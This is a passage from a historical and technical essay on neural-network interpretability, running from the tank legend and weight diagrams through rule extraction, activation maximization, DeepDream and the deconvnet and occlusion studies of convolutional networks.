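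Branwen found no report of any such experiment. The earliest printed version in his collection is in a 1992 paper by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who called the story a "legend". A similar story appears in a BBC television series broadcast in November 1991. Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word "legend" when he retold the story in a book the same year, and that he cited no source in either place. The details also vary between versions. The Dreyfus brothers put the tanks in sunshine, while Fraser puts them under cloud. In 2011, Marvin Minsky blamed two rolls of film that had come out differently in development.

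Two later recollections suggest that the story dates from the 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in a 2013 email that it came from him. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a "random net" that detected tanks in pictures, and he suggested there that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that he and colleagues at Philco-Ford had worked on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1962–63. He wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure.

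Branwen guesses that Fredkin had heard about Kanal's project, and that people who repeated his question gradually turned it into a finding. This is plausible, but the two accounts don't fully match. Fredkin remembered a trained random net, whereas Kanal's group designed the units' receptive fields and estimated the weights statistically, without iterative training. The group's preliminary study also describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images, so if this was the system Fredkin heard about, his objection may well have been wrong. The documented parts of the story are therefore a tank-recognition project with no known failure and Fredkin's recollection, fifty years later, of the question he asked.

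Even if true, the story would be weak evidence that networks are impossible to understand. In every version that explains the failure, someone works out what the network had learned, usually by comparing the photographs, and no one tries and fails to read the weights. A brightness detector would also be unusually easy to spot in a simple one-layer network, because nearly all its weights would have the same sign. The Dreyfus brothers used the story to argue instead that a network will not generalize as people do unless it shares much of the human brain's structure and experience. The lesson about opacity came later and has persisted despite doubts about the facts. James Bridle's *New Dark Age* (2018) calls the story "probably apocryphal" but still takes from it that artificial intelligence will be "ultimately inscrutable" to people.

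A better-attested case of the same kind of mistake dates from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a Humvee by copying his own driving. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. He then tested the network's responses to many different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass. Pomerleau described this work as opening up "the black box", but he was speaking 25 years later and may not have used the phrase at the time.

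### Drawing the weights

Other researchers had been looking inside networks since 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, with 12 people in each. The network received a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", and had to output the relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained no information about age or nationality. These units fed a layer of only six, so each person had to be represented by six numbers.

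After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, the network also answered the other four correctly. To see how, the group drew each of the six units as a grid of squares, one for each person. White squares showed positive weights, black squares showed negative ones, and larger squares meant larger weights. One unit had positive weights from one nationality and negative weights from the other. Another separated the generations, and a third the two branches of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place in the other tree had similar codes, and what the network learned about one family could help it with the other.

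This is a good explanation of a very small network. It gives several units a role and connects those roles to correct answers on facts outside the training set, although there were only four such facts. The explanation depends on every input having a name. A reader can compare the weights from Colin and his father and see that they differ by generation. In a digit network, the inputs would be labeled "row 7, column 12" and "row 7, column 13", which give only pixel positions.

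Hinton drew a digit network in the same way for a general audience in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience* (1992). A box in the article has nine panels, one for each hidden unit in a network with 256 inputs and ten outputs. Each panel shows the unit's 256 incoming weights as a picture, along with its ten outgoing weights, with red for positive and yellow for negative. Together they show all 2,394 weights on the network's connections. The caption explains the colours and notes that the third output unit is the most active when the input is a 3, without explaining what any of the hidden units detects or why the network did not read this 3 as an 8.

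The drawing shows nine hidden units for ten digits, so the network cannot have a separate hidden unit for each digit and must recognize at least some digits from combinations of units. Elsewhere in the article, Hinton described backpropagation as "quite good at creating sensible representations in the hidden units", in the same year that Robinson called such units largely uninterpretable. With 19 hidden and output units, Hinton's network was just within the limit that Null and Lobur later set for understanding. The magazine illustration showed all of the network's weights but left most of how it worked unexplained.

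### Grouping the activations

Drawing weights becomes less useful as networks grow. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk in the mid-1980s. It learned to pronounce English text and had 18,629 adjustable weights. Its input was a window of seven characters, with 29 units for each. A layer of 80 hidden units connected these to 26 output units, which described the sound of the middle letter.

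Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the hidden layer's activations for different sounds instead of reading the weights. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as in "cat", they averaged each of the 80 hidden units' activations over all the words in which the pairing occurred, which gave a list of 80 numbers. They then repeatedly joined the two most similar lists or groups until everything belonged to one tree. The deepest division in the tree was between vowels and consonants, and similar-sounding consonants tended to be close together.

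They repeated this with three networks that had started from different random weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were nearly the same. A unit-by-unit description of one network would therefore not have fitted the others, but a description of which sounds the hidden layer treated as similar applied to all three. Removing some hidden units also left the network's speech understandable, which suggests that no single unit was indispensable.

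The trees are weaker evidence than they look. The designers had described the target sounds by features such as voicing and tongue position, so similar sounds already had similar targets. Almost any network that learned the task would need to group them somewhere before the output. The trees also do not show how the weights turn seven characters into such a grouping, so no one could use them to predict how NETtalk would mispronounce an unfamiliar word.

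R. Paul Gorman and Sejnowski looked more closely at individual hidden units in 1988, with a network that sorted sonar echoes into those from a metal cylinder and those from a rock of similar shape. The network's input was 60 numbers giving an echo's energy in different frequency bands. Their best networks classified 90.4% of the test echoes correctly, against 82.7% for a method that compared each echo with stored examples. They analyzed a smaller network with three hidden units.

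Gorman and Sejnowski looked at each weight multiplied by its input, because even a large weight has no effect when the sonar echo has no energy in that frequency band. Grouping the echoes by these products showed which parts of the signal drove each hidden unit. They concluded that the units responded to the range of frequencies an echo covered and to how it began and died away. They also found that the network's strategy was similar to that of trained human listeners. Frequency bands are harder to interpret than names in a family tree, but sonar engineers already have terms for bandwidth and decay.

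### An edge detector that measured curvature

Sejnowski's work with Sidney Lehky exposed a problem with all attempts to identify a unit's function from what activates it. The cells that Hubel and Wiesel had studied in cats respond best to bars and edges, and since the early 1960s most researchers had assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, pointed out that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges. The cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and to gradual changes in brightness. Sejnowski and Lehky wrote that it was "by no means obvious" how to infer such a cell's function from its responses.

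They chose the task of estimating a surface's curvature from its shading, which has nothing to do with boundaries. At any point, a curved surface bends most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The amounts of bending in these two directions are called the principal curvatures. On a cylinder, one of them is zero. Estimating them from a picture is difficult because the brightness of a surface also depends on where the light comes from and which way the surface faces.

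*Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a network with 122 input units, modelled on cells that supply the visual cortex, followed by 27 hidden units and 24 outputs. The outputs represented the size and direction of a surface's principal curvatures. Lehky and Sejnowski used backpropagation to train the network on computer-generated images of smoothly curved surfaces under different lighting. The surfaces filled the network's field of view, so the training images contained no outlines.

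The researchers then examined the hidden units as a physiologist would examine cells, mapping which parts of the input excited or inhibited each one and testing them with bars of light. Many had elongated excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, much like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found. A physiologist who recorded from one of these units without knowing its history would probably have called it a bar or edge detector. But the unit had never received an image of an edge during training, and the network used it to work out how a surface was curved.

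A simplified calculation shows how one set of weights can do both jobs. Give a unit three inputs in a row with weights −1, 0 and +1. For an edge with brightness 0, 0, 1, the sum is 1. Now suppose the inputs come from a gently curved surface of height $z(x)$, lit from one side. For small slopes, brightness varies roughly in proportion to the slope:

$$I(x) \approx a - b\,\frac{dz}{dx}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dI}{dx} \approx -b\,\frac{d^2z}{dx^2}$$

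The unit subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right, so it measures $dI/dx$, which here is proportional to the curvature. A flat surface has the same brightness everywhere and gives 0, however it is tilted. A gentle bulge with brightness 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 gives 0.2, and a bulge that curves twice as sharply gives 0.4. But if the light moves to the other side, $b$ changes sign and the gentle bulge gives −0.2, the same as a hollow under the original light. The network therefore had to combine many units to separate the shape from the lighting.

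The incoming weights alone therefore do not determine a unit's function. Lehky and Sejnowski also mapped each hidden unit's outgoing weights, which they called its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field on the input side. These maps showed that some hidden units mainly helped the network determine the direction in which the surface curved, while others helped it tell bulges from hollows.

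The same ambiguity can arise in a digit network. Two hidden units might both respond to ink in the centre of the image. If one has a large positive weight to the output for 1 and little effect on the other outputs, it provides evidence of an upright stroke. If the other has a large negative weight to the output for 0, it provides evidence that the middle is not empty. Pictures of their incoming weights would be identical. The designers' remark that some kernels in the 1989 zip-code networks resembled derivative estimators concerned only the incoming weights. Hinton's 1992 panels showed both incoming and outgoing weights.

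Lehky and Sejnowski had chosen the task, so unlike people who study brains or ready-made networks, they knew before they started that the units served to compute curvature. Their result shows that finding an "edge detector" leaves at least two explanations open, but it does not show that real cells in the visual cortex also compute curvature. Their network had 51 hidden and output units, well above the number at which Null and Lobur declared understanding impossible, and they had assigned roles to many of its parts 15 years before that textbook came out.

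### Turning weights into rules

During the 1990s a separate group of researchers tried to replace networks with something a person could read from start to finish. Doctors and biologists already had programs that gave reasons as if–then rules, and many were reluctant to trade these for a network that was more accurate but gave no reasons. In a 1995 survey, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle called methods that extract rules from a network's individual units "decompositional" and methods that use only its answers "pedagogical".

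In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method that derives M-of-N rules from a network's weights. Such a rule is satisfied when at least M of its N conditions are true. These rules suit neural networks because a unit adds up evidence, so it often doesn't matter which conditions hold as long as enough of them do.

As an example, suppose that a unit recognizes a 9 from five hand-designed features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and that its bias is −7:

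| Feature | Weight after training | Weight after grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Loop in the upper half | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Stroke end at the bottom | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| No ink at the lower left | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Horizontal stroke in the middle | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Stroke end at the right | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The method begins by grouping similar weights and replacing each one with its group's average, which gives the last column. It then looks for groups that can never change the unit's decision. With none, one, two or three of the large-weight features present, the total is −7, −3, 1 or 5. The two small weights can add at most 0.4, which never turns a negative total positive, so the method deletes them. Next it retrains the biases while keeping the weights fixed. Suppose the bias moves to −6. The total is now above zero exactly when at least two of the three remaining features are present, so the method can discard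 the numbers and write:

*If at least 2 of these 3 are true (loop in the upper half, stroke end at the bottom, no ink at the lower left), then the digit is a 9.*

Both the rule's logic and its faults are easy to see. A 4 with an open top has a stroke end at the bottom and no ink at the lower left, so this unit would mistake it for a 9. That mistake would take longer to notice in a list of weights. The format is also compact. A 2-of-3 rule becomes three separate rules when written only with "and", and a 10-of-20 rule becomes 184,756.

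Towell and Shavlik applied the method to networks built from biologists' approximate rules about DNA. Units in these networks stood for particular concepts, and the networks were then trained on examples to correct the rules. One task was to recognize promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks, but that does not guarantee that they gave the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of two-way decisions. The method also assumes that units are nearly always fully on or fully off, and that each one still stands for its original concept after training. Units in a network that starts from random weights have no original concepts, so the method might produce a clear rule about "hidden unit 7" without explaining what that unit represents.

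Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) avoids hidden units altogether. It treats the network as an oracle that will classify any input, and grows a decision tree that imitates it. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final label. TREPAN first labels the training examples with the network's own answers, including its mistakes. At each step it then expands the part of the tree where there is most to gain, using the score

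$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

TREPAN scores each point $n$ in the tree by multiplying its reach, the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive there, by one minus its fidelity, the fraction of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. A point that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A point that 10% reach, with 70% agreement, scores 0.03. TREPAN therefore expands the first point before the second, even though the tree agrees with the network less often at the second.

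TREPAN chooses each question by searching for an M-of-N test that best separates the network's answers. Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of examples deep in the tree, where few training cases satisfy all the earlier conditions. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy those conditions and uses the network to classify them too. It stops when the inputs at a point in the tree almost certainly all get the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit set to keep it readable.

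Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems, including diagnosing heart disease and guessing the party of a member of Congress from voting records. The trees gave the same answer as the network on about 86% of test cases for promoters and about 96% for the voting records, with the other two problems in between. They were also usually more accurate than trees grown directly from the training data. Such a tree is useful to a doctor who wants a readable approximation of the network. It is limited as an explanation, because its answer differs from the network's in about one promoter case in seven, and even when the two agree, they may reach the answer in different ways. TREPAN never examines the network's units, so it cannot predict what would happen if someone removed one.

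Both methods worked best on data whose columns already had meanings, such as "voted for the budget resolution" or "the letter 35 places before the gene is T", which can go straight into a rule. A rule for a digit network with 256 pixels might require at least 40 of 90 listed pixels to be dark. That rule is short enough to print, but it doesn't describe the shape the ink makes, and moving the digit by one pixel can change most of the listed values. TREPAN also generates inputs by drawing a value for each feature separately. This is reasonable for many medical records, but it turns an image into speckle, and the network's outputs on speckle reveal little about how it recognizes a 4. The hand-built reader of 1988 would have suited these methods much better, because its small network received named features such as stroke ends and arcs. The networks that replaced it had no such named inputs to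 use in rules.

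## Pictures of what a unit responds to, 2006–2024

From 2006 onwards, researchers made pictures of what the units in a trained network respond to, first for digit networks and then for networks that classify photographs. Unlike a rule, a picture doesn't need named inputs, because people can recognize a shape without a word for each pixel. Such a picture suggests a unit's role, but someone still has to check that the suggestion is right.

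### Running a digit network backwards

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) describes a network that could both recognize and generate images of handwritten digits. An image entered through 784 pixel units and passed through two layers of 500 units to a top layer of 2,000. Ten label units, one for each digit, also connected to the top layer. Each unit was either on or off, and the sigmoid of its total input gave the probability that it turned on. The researchers trained the layers one at a time, each to model the activity in the layer below, and then adjusted all of the roughly 1.7 million weights together. This took about a week. The finished network misclassified 1.25% of the MNIST test digits, compared with about 1.5% for the best ordinary networks with no built-in knowledge of images.

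To make the network draw a 3, Hinton and colleagues kept the label unit for 3 on while they updated the top two layers in turn, a process called Gibbs sampling. In each round, the 2,000 top units took new values based on the label units and the 500 units below, and then those 500 units took new values based on the top layer. After many rounds, the two layers settle into states compatible with each other and with the label, and a single pass down through the lower layers turns those states into an image. The group ran 1,000 rounds between drawings and printed ten drawings of each digit. They also started the process from random speckle and produced an image every 20 rounds to show what the top layers had "in mind". They meant this phrase literally, because in their view a mental state is the state of an imaginary outside world in which the network's internal representation would be an accurate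 perception, and the drawing shows that world.

The drawings are a good way to see what the network as a whole counts as a 3. If it had learned only 3s with flat tops, someone looking through enough drawings would probably notice. But hundreds of hidden units contribute to every drawing, and the drawing doesn't show which of them supplied the upper curve. Also, below the top two layers, the network uses one set of weights to carry activity up from an image and another to carry it down to produce a drawing. The two sets start out the same but can diverge in the last stage of training, so the drawings are only indirect evidence about the weights used to read digits.

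### Pen strokes in the first layer

Other groups looked for pictures of what single units respond to. They often used autoencoders, networks that learn, without labels, to reproduce their input. An encoder turns the image into a code, which is a list of activations, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code.

Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model*, added the requirement that each unit of the code be active for only a few images. For an image $X$ with code $Z$, training minimizes

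$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Z - W_C X\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - W_D \bar{Z}\rVert^2$$

Here $W_C$ and $W_D$ are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and $\bar{Z}$ is the code after a function has pushed most of its values close to 0 and kept the rest no higher than 1. The left term is small when the encoder predicts the code well, and the right term is small when the decoder rebuilds the image well.

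The group trained a network with 196 code units on the 60,000 MNIST training digits and drew each unit's weights as a picture. Each picture showed an elementary part of a digit, either a straight stroke or a curly one. Most digits could be rebuilt by adding a few of these parts together. In the printed example, most of the parts have a strength of 1 and two have a strength of 0.8. The code's values are never negative, so the decoder can only add parts, and it can use only a few at a time. This helps explain why the units learned strokes, which many digits share.

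Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, got strokes by a different method. They set a random fraction of each digit's pixels to 0 and trained the autoencoder to restore the original. Because any single pixel may be missing, a unit has to draw on a larger pattern to help restore it. When no pixels were destroyed, many units' pictures were nearly uniform grey and looked much like their random starting weights. As the group destroyed more pixels, up to half of them, more units became detectors for blobs, strokes and, at the higher levels, whole characters. The pictures of two units shown in close-up changed with the amount of destruction, even though each started from the same random weights every time.

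Training with missing pixels also improved accuracy. On a version of the task with 10,000 training digits, the group used the autoencoders' weights to initialize networks with three hidden layers, then trained those networks on labels. These networks got 2.80% of the test digits wrong, against 3.46% for networks that started from ordinary autoencoders. The best result came from training with 10% of the pixels missing, but the paper's large panels of strokes and characters come from 25% and 50%, so the most recognizable features did not produce the most accurate network. The networks that started from ordinary autoencoders were still right about 96.5% of the time, even though many of the autoencoders' units had pictures with no recognizable pattern. Training on labels may have changed those units' weights afterwards.

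Both groups trained their features to redraw digits, and a stroke is an obvious unit for drawing. A network trained only to classify digits might learn different features. The online guide ml4a shows the weights of two small networks trained this way. One has no hidden layer, so each output unit has a weight for every pixel, and the ten pictures look like blurry digits. The picture for 0 is dark in the centre, where the weights are low, because ink there is evidence against a 0. The other network has a hidden layer of ten units. Some of their pictures look like digits but don't match any real one, and others look like half loops, diagonal lines or holes. The output for 0 has positive weights from hidden units that respond to ink around the rim and negative weights from those that respond to ink in the middle. The weights for 1 are almost the reverse.

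The pictures partly match the strokes and loops hoped for in introductory lessons. They include half loops but also imitation digits, which aren't predicted in any lesson and have no obvious name.

### Searching for the best image

Weights make a readable picture only in the first hidden layer, where each weight belongs to a pixel. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed a method for units in any layer, which they called activation maximization. It looks for the image that makes a chosen unit as active as possible:

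$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image and $h_{ij}$ is the total input to unit $i$ in layer $j$, before the sigmoid. The trained weights and biases $\theta$ stay fixed. The search keeps the norm $\lVert x\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, at a set value $\rho$. Without a limit like this, there may be no best image, since repeatedly doubling every pixel value can keep raising $h_{ij}$.

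The search uses gradient ascent. Like training, it follows slopes, but it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The program computes how fast the activation rises with each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, rescales the image to norm $\rho$, and repeats.

A unit with only two pixels shows what happens. Suppose its weights are 3 and 4, so that $h = 3x_1 + 4x_2$. The slopes are simply the weights, whatever the image. Start from the image (1, 0), where $h = 3$, with $\rho = 1$ and a step size of 0.5:

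$$(1,\,0) + 0.5\,(3,\,4) = (2.5,\,2) \;\rightarrow\; (0.78,\,0.62), \qquad h \approx 4.84$$

$$(0.78,\,0.62) + 0.5\,(3,\,4) = (2.28,\,2.62) \;\rightarrow\; (0.66,\,0.75), \qquad h \approx 4.99$$

The arrows mark the rescaling. Further steps bring the image closer and closer to (0.6, 0.8), where $h = 5$. This is the weight vector (3, 4) divided by its own length. The same holds for any linear unit, because $w \cdot x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert \cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the weights and the image. With both lengths fixed, the product is largest when the angle is zero, so

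$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

For first-layer units, activation maximization produces the same weight pictures that people were already drawing. For a classifier with no hidden layer, it produces the blurry digits shown in ml4a.

The image that a unit responds to most strongly may be impossible to draw. For example, the 3-by-3 detector for a vertical stroke has weights of +1 down the middle column and −1 everywhere else. A real bar down the middle has a norm of $\sqrt{3}$ and scores 3. The best image with the same norm scores about 5.2, but it has 0.58 in the middle column and −0.58 elsewhere, and a real pen stroke can't produce negative values. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixel values between 0 and 1 on MNIST, found that the pictures got worse, and let the values go outside that range.

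In deeper layers, the slopes depend on the image. For a unit that takes input with weights $v_k$ from first-layer units with weight vectors $w_k$, the slope is

$$\nabla h = \sum_k v_k\,\sigma'(w_k \cdot x)\,w_k$$

This is a mixture of the first-layer pictures. The factor $\sigma'$ is close to 0 for any first-layer unit that is already fully on or fully off, so such a unit adds almost nothing to the mixture. Different units contribute as the image changes, and searches that start from different images could end at different images.

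Erhan and colleagues expected that searching for an image that strongly activates a unit would give different results from different starting images. They tested two kinds of network with three hidden layers, one a stack of denoising autoencoders and the other built like the lower part of the 2006 drawing network. For the digit experiments, they trained both on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits without labels. For each unit in the second and third layers, they ran the search from nine images of random pixels. Most of the nine runs ended with roughly the same prominent pattern and nearly the same activation. The group called this surprising because nothing guarantees that a third-layer unit's activation has only one peak.

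Some of the third-layer pictures looked like "pseudo-digits". The group judged that pictures from higher layers showed more complicated patterns, built from combinations of lower-layer features. They also made pictures by holding one hidden unit on and letting the drawing network draw. The average of these drawings looked like a digit or two overlapping digits, while activation maximization gave something closer to part of a digit. They thought activation maximization might describe the unit more accurately, because all the other units also influence the drawings. They acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

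They ran one numerical check, in which they fed the best image for each unit back into the network and recorded how strongly it activated all the units in the group, after correcting for units that respond to nearly everything. Each image mainly activated the unit it was made for, which rules out the method producing the same generic pattern for every unit. The check does not show that a unit whose picture resembles a loop responds to the loops people write.

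The method's reliability also depended on the images being small and simple. With patches of natural photographs, repeated searches for the image that most activated a unit converged on the same result at 12 by 12 pixels but not at 20 by 20. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method worked on MNIST because digits are a simple set of images.

### From digits to photographs

Photographs became the main subject after 2012, when a convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up.

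Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximization to a similar network, which they had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For a class $c$ they searched for the image $I$ that maximizes

$$S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$$

where $S_c$ is the total input to the output unit for the class. The penalty plays the part of the fixed norm in the 2009 method, and for a linear unit the answer is again the weight vector rescaled, this time $w/2\lambda$. The search started from a blank image. The results show several aspects of a class's appearance mixed together in one picture.

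They maximized the score $S_c$ rather than the probability that the network assigns to the class, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. Suppose there are only two classes, a dog with a score of 5 and a cat with a score of 3. The network's probability for the dog is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Raising the dog's score to 7 lifts this to 98%, and so does lowering the cat's score to 1. A search that maximizes the probability can therefore succeed by making the image less like a cat, without adding any features of a dog. When the group maximized the probability instead, the pictures were less clear.

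### Why the search produces noise

For networks trained on photographs, a search with too few restrictions tends to produce something like television static. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a unit's slope for each value is 0.01, positive or negative, then moving every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases activation raises the total by about 15. On a scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.01 are barely visible. The search maximises only activation, so it does not favour a visible ear over thousands of these small changes.

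Training doesn't remove this sensitivity, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Suppose a unit takes four pixels in a row, with weights of 3, −1, 3 and −1. On a smooth patch where all four pixels equal $c$, its total is $4c$, the same as for a unit with four weights of 1. If the training images were all smooth, the two units would respond identically to them. But among images with a norm of 2, the best one for the evenly weighted unit is (1, 1, 1, 1), which scores 4, while the best one for the other is the striped pattern (1.34, −0.45, 1.34, −0.45), which scores 8.9. A search for the other unit's best image would therefore return stripes even though the training images contained none.

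Researchers deal with this by regularization, which adds conditions that steer the search towards preferred kinds of image. For the four-pixel unit, a penalty on the size of the image, like Simonyan and colleagues', stops the values from growing but does not remove the stripes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the resulting image is (3, −1, 3, −1). Also adding a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, with the last pixel treated as a neighbour of the first, changes the image to about (1.22, 0.78, 1.22, 0.78) and makes the stripes nine times weaker. Blurring the image between steps has a broadly similar effect.

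Another approach is to shift the image at random during the search, so that it has to score well in slightly different positions. Half the time the unit's weights apply as usual, and half the time they are effectively −1, 3, −1 and 3. They average 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the best image is completely even. Small rotations and changes of scale work on the same principle. A much stronger condition is to search only among images that a separate picture-making network can produce. The results can look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the network.

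Earlier pictures had been hard to recognize. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularization methods that, when combined, made the pictures clearer. The paper also offered a tool that displays a network's activations live while someone moves in front of a webcam, so people can immediately test their ideas about a unit.

Regularization changes what a picture shows about a unit. The even image fairly summarizes how the four-pixel unit behaves on smooth photographs, but it doesn't show that stripes excite the unit more than twice as much. The noisy picture does show this, but it is useless for guessing how the unit responds to ordinary images. Later work on images that fool classifiers used the kind of sensitivity that regularized pictures leave out.

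### DeepDream and after

The technique became famous in June 2015, when three Google engineers described it in *Inceptionism*, a post on the company's research blog (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They opened by admitting that "we actually understand surprisingly little" of why some models work and others don't. Besides amplifying features they had chosen, they amplified whatever the network detected in a photograph, as described in a passage reprinted in Bibliobytes' *Google Builds "Hallucinating" Neural Network* (2015).

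One way to do this is to maximize half the sum of the squared activations in a layer. If $a_i$ are the activations, the slope is

$$\nabla\,\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2 = \sum_i a_i\,\nabla a_i$$

so each unit pulls on the image in proportion to how active it already is. A unit at 3 pulls six times as hard as a unit at 0.5. If a cloud slightly activates a unit that responds to dogs, the search makes the cloud a little more dog-like, which activates the unit more, and after enough steps there is a dog in the sky.

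Google released the program as DeepDream, and it grew into a small art movement, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recount in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The dream images are hard to use as explanations because many units, as well as the photograph, shape each one. In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert returned to single units in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal *Distill*. They used the same techniques to show what individual neurons do in a network trained on photographs, and the article's title is now the usual name for the method.

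### Several pictures for one unit

A single best image can mislead even when it is clear. Suppose a unit takes the larger of two results, one from the 3-by-3 detector for a vertical stroke and the other from the same detector turned on its side. It responds equally well to both kinds of stroke. A search that starts from an image slightly closer to a vertical stroke will end at the vertical one, and the resulting picture will show no sign of the horizontal one. Averaging the two best images doesn't help. At the norm used before, each scores 5.2, while their average, rescaled to that norm, scores 3.9 and looks like neither stroke. Erhan and colleagues had suggested three options for when searches disagree: average the images, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. For this unit, only showing them all would reveal both strokes.

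Convolutional networks are designed to contain many units like this. Photograph networks commonly use max pooling, which keeps the highest activation in each small block where the early digit networks took an average, so a feature has the same effect wherever in the block it appears. A complete description of a unit therefore has to include the changes that have little effect on it. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* shows the image that activates a typical unit most, next to a picture of the directions in which that image can change with little effect. One way to find such directions is to measure how sharply the activation falls on each side of the peak. For a small step $t$ along a direction with curvature $k$, the activation drops by about $\tfrac{1}{2}kt^2$, so it changes least along directions with a small $k$.

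In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) objected that measuring the curvature around a unit's peak response describes only inputs close to that peak, and that units in higher layers are unaffected by some changes too complicated for a single curvature to capture. They started instead from real photographs. For each feature map in a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, they found the nine validation images that activated it most and worked out which parts of each image were responsible.

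Their tool was a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the layers in reverse. It keeps one activation in a layer, sets the others to zero, and carries that one back towards the pixels. Where the original network took the highest value in a block, the deconvnet returns the signal to that value's recorded position. It then replaces negative values with 0, applies the original kernels flipped horizontally and vertically, and continues to the layer below.

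Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same as computing the slope of the activation with respect to the pixels. The two differ only at the ReLU units. If $R$ is the signal coming back to a unit whose original input was $X$, then

$$\text{slope: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(X>0), \qquad \text{deconvnet: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(R>0)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the unit was off and a signal of 2 comes back, the slope method passes on 0 and the deconvnet passes on 2. If the unit was on and −2 comes back, the slope method passes on −2 and the deconvnet passes on 0. The deconvnet thus throws away the negative signals, which are evidence about what would have made the activation lower.

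The nine deconvnet pictures for a map were often more alike than the nine photographs. The photographs for one map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the map was responding to grass in the background, not the objects in front. The layers also formed a rough progression. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh and to printed text, the fourth to features such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varied poses. People who teach with digit networks hope to find this sort of hierarchy in them, though this network did a much harder task.

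Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve Krizhevsky's network. The pictures showed that its first-layer kernels responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between, and that moving the kernels four pixels at a time caused distortions in the second layer. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the kernels from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the step from four pixels to two, and the new network classified photographs more accurately.

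### Putting the pictures to the test

For most of this period, people judged these pictures by eye. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this a major limitation, because the interpretation is subjective and usually done by the people who invented the method. A picture's maker might see a dog's face where someone else sees a bear's, and either could be wrong about what the unit does.

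Zeiler and Fergus made one of the better early checks of such pictures. They slid a grey square across a photograph, covering a different part each time, and recorded how a feature map and the network's final answer changed. Covering the part highlighted in the picture of the map made the map less active, as it should if the picture was right. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most active map responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball".

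In their other two printed examples, the strongest map did not respond to the feature that mattered most to the answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map responded to the writing on the car, but the answer depended most on the wheel. In another, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the answer depended on a dog. The pictures of the maps were correct in both cases, but anyone who used them to guess why the network gave its answer would have guessed wrong. Lehky and Sejnowski had made a similar point in 1988 by mapping what their hidden units sent onward as well as what those units received.

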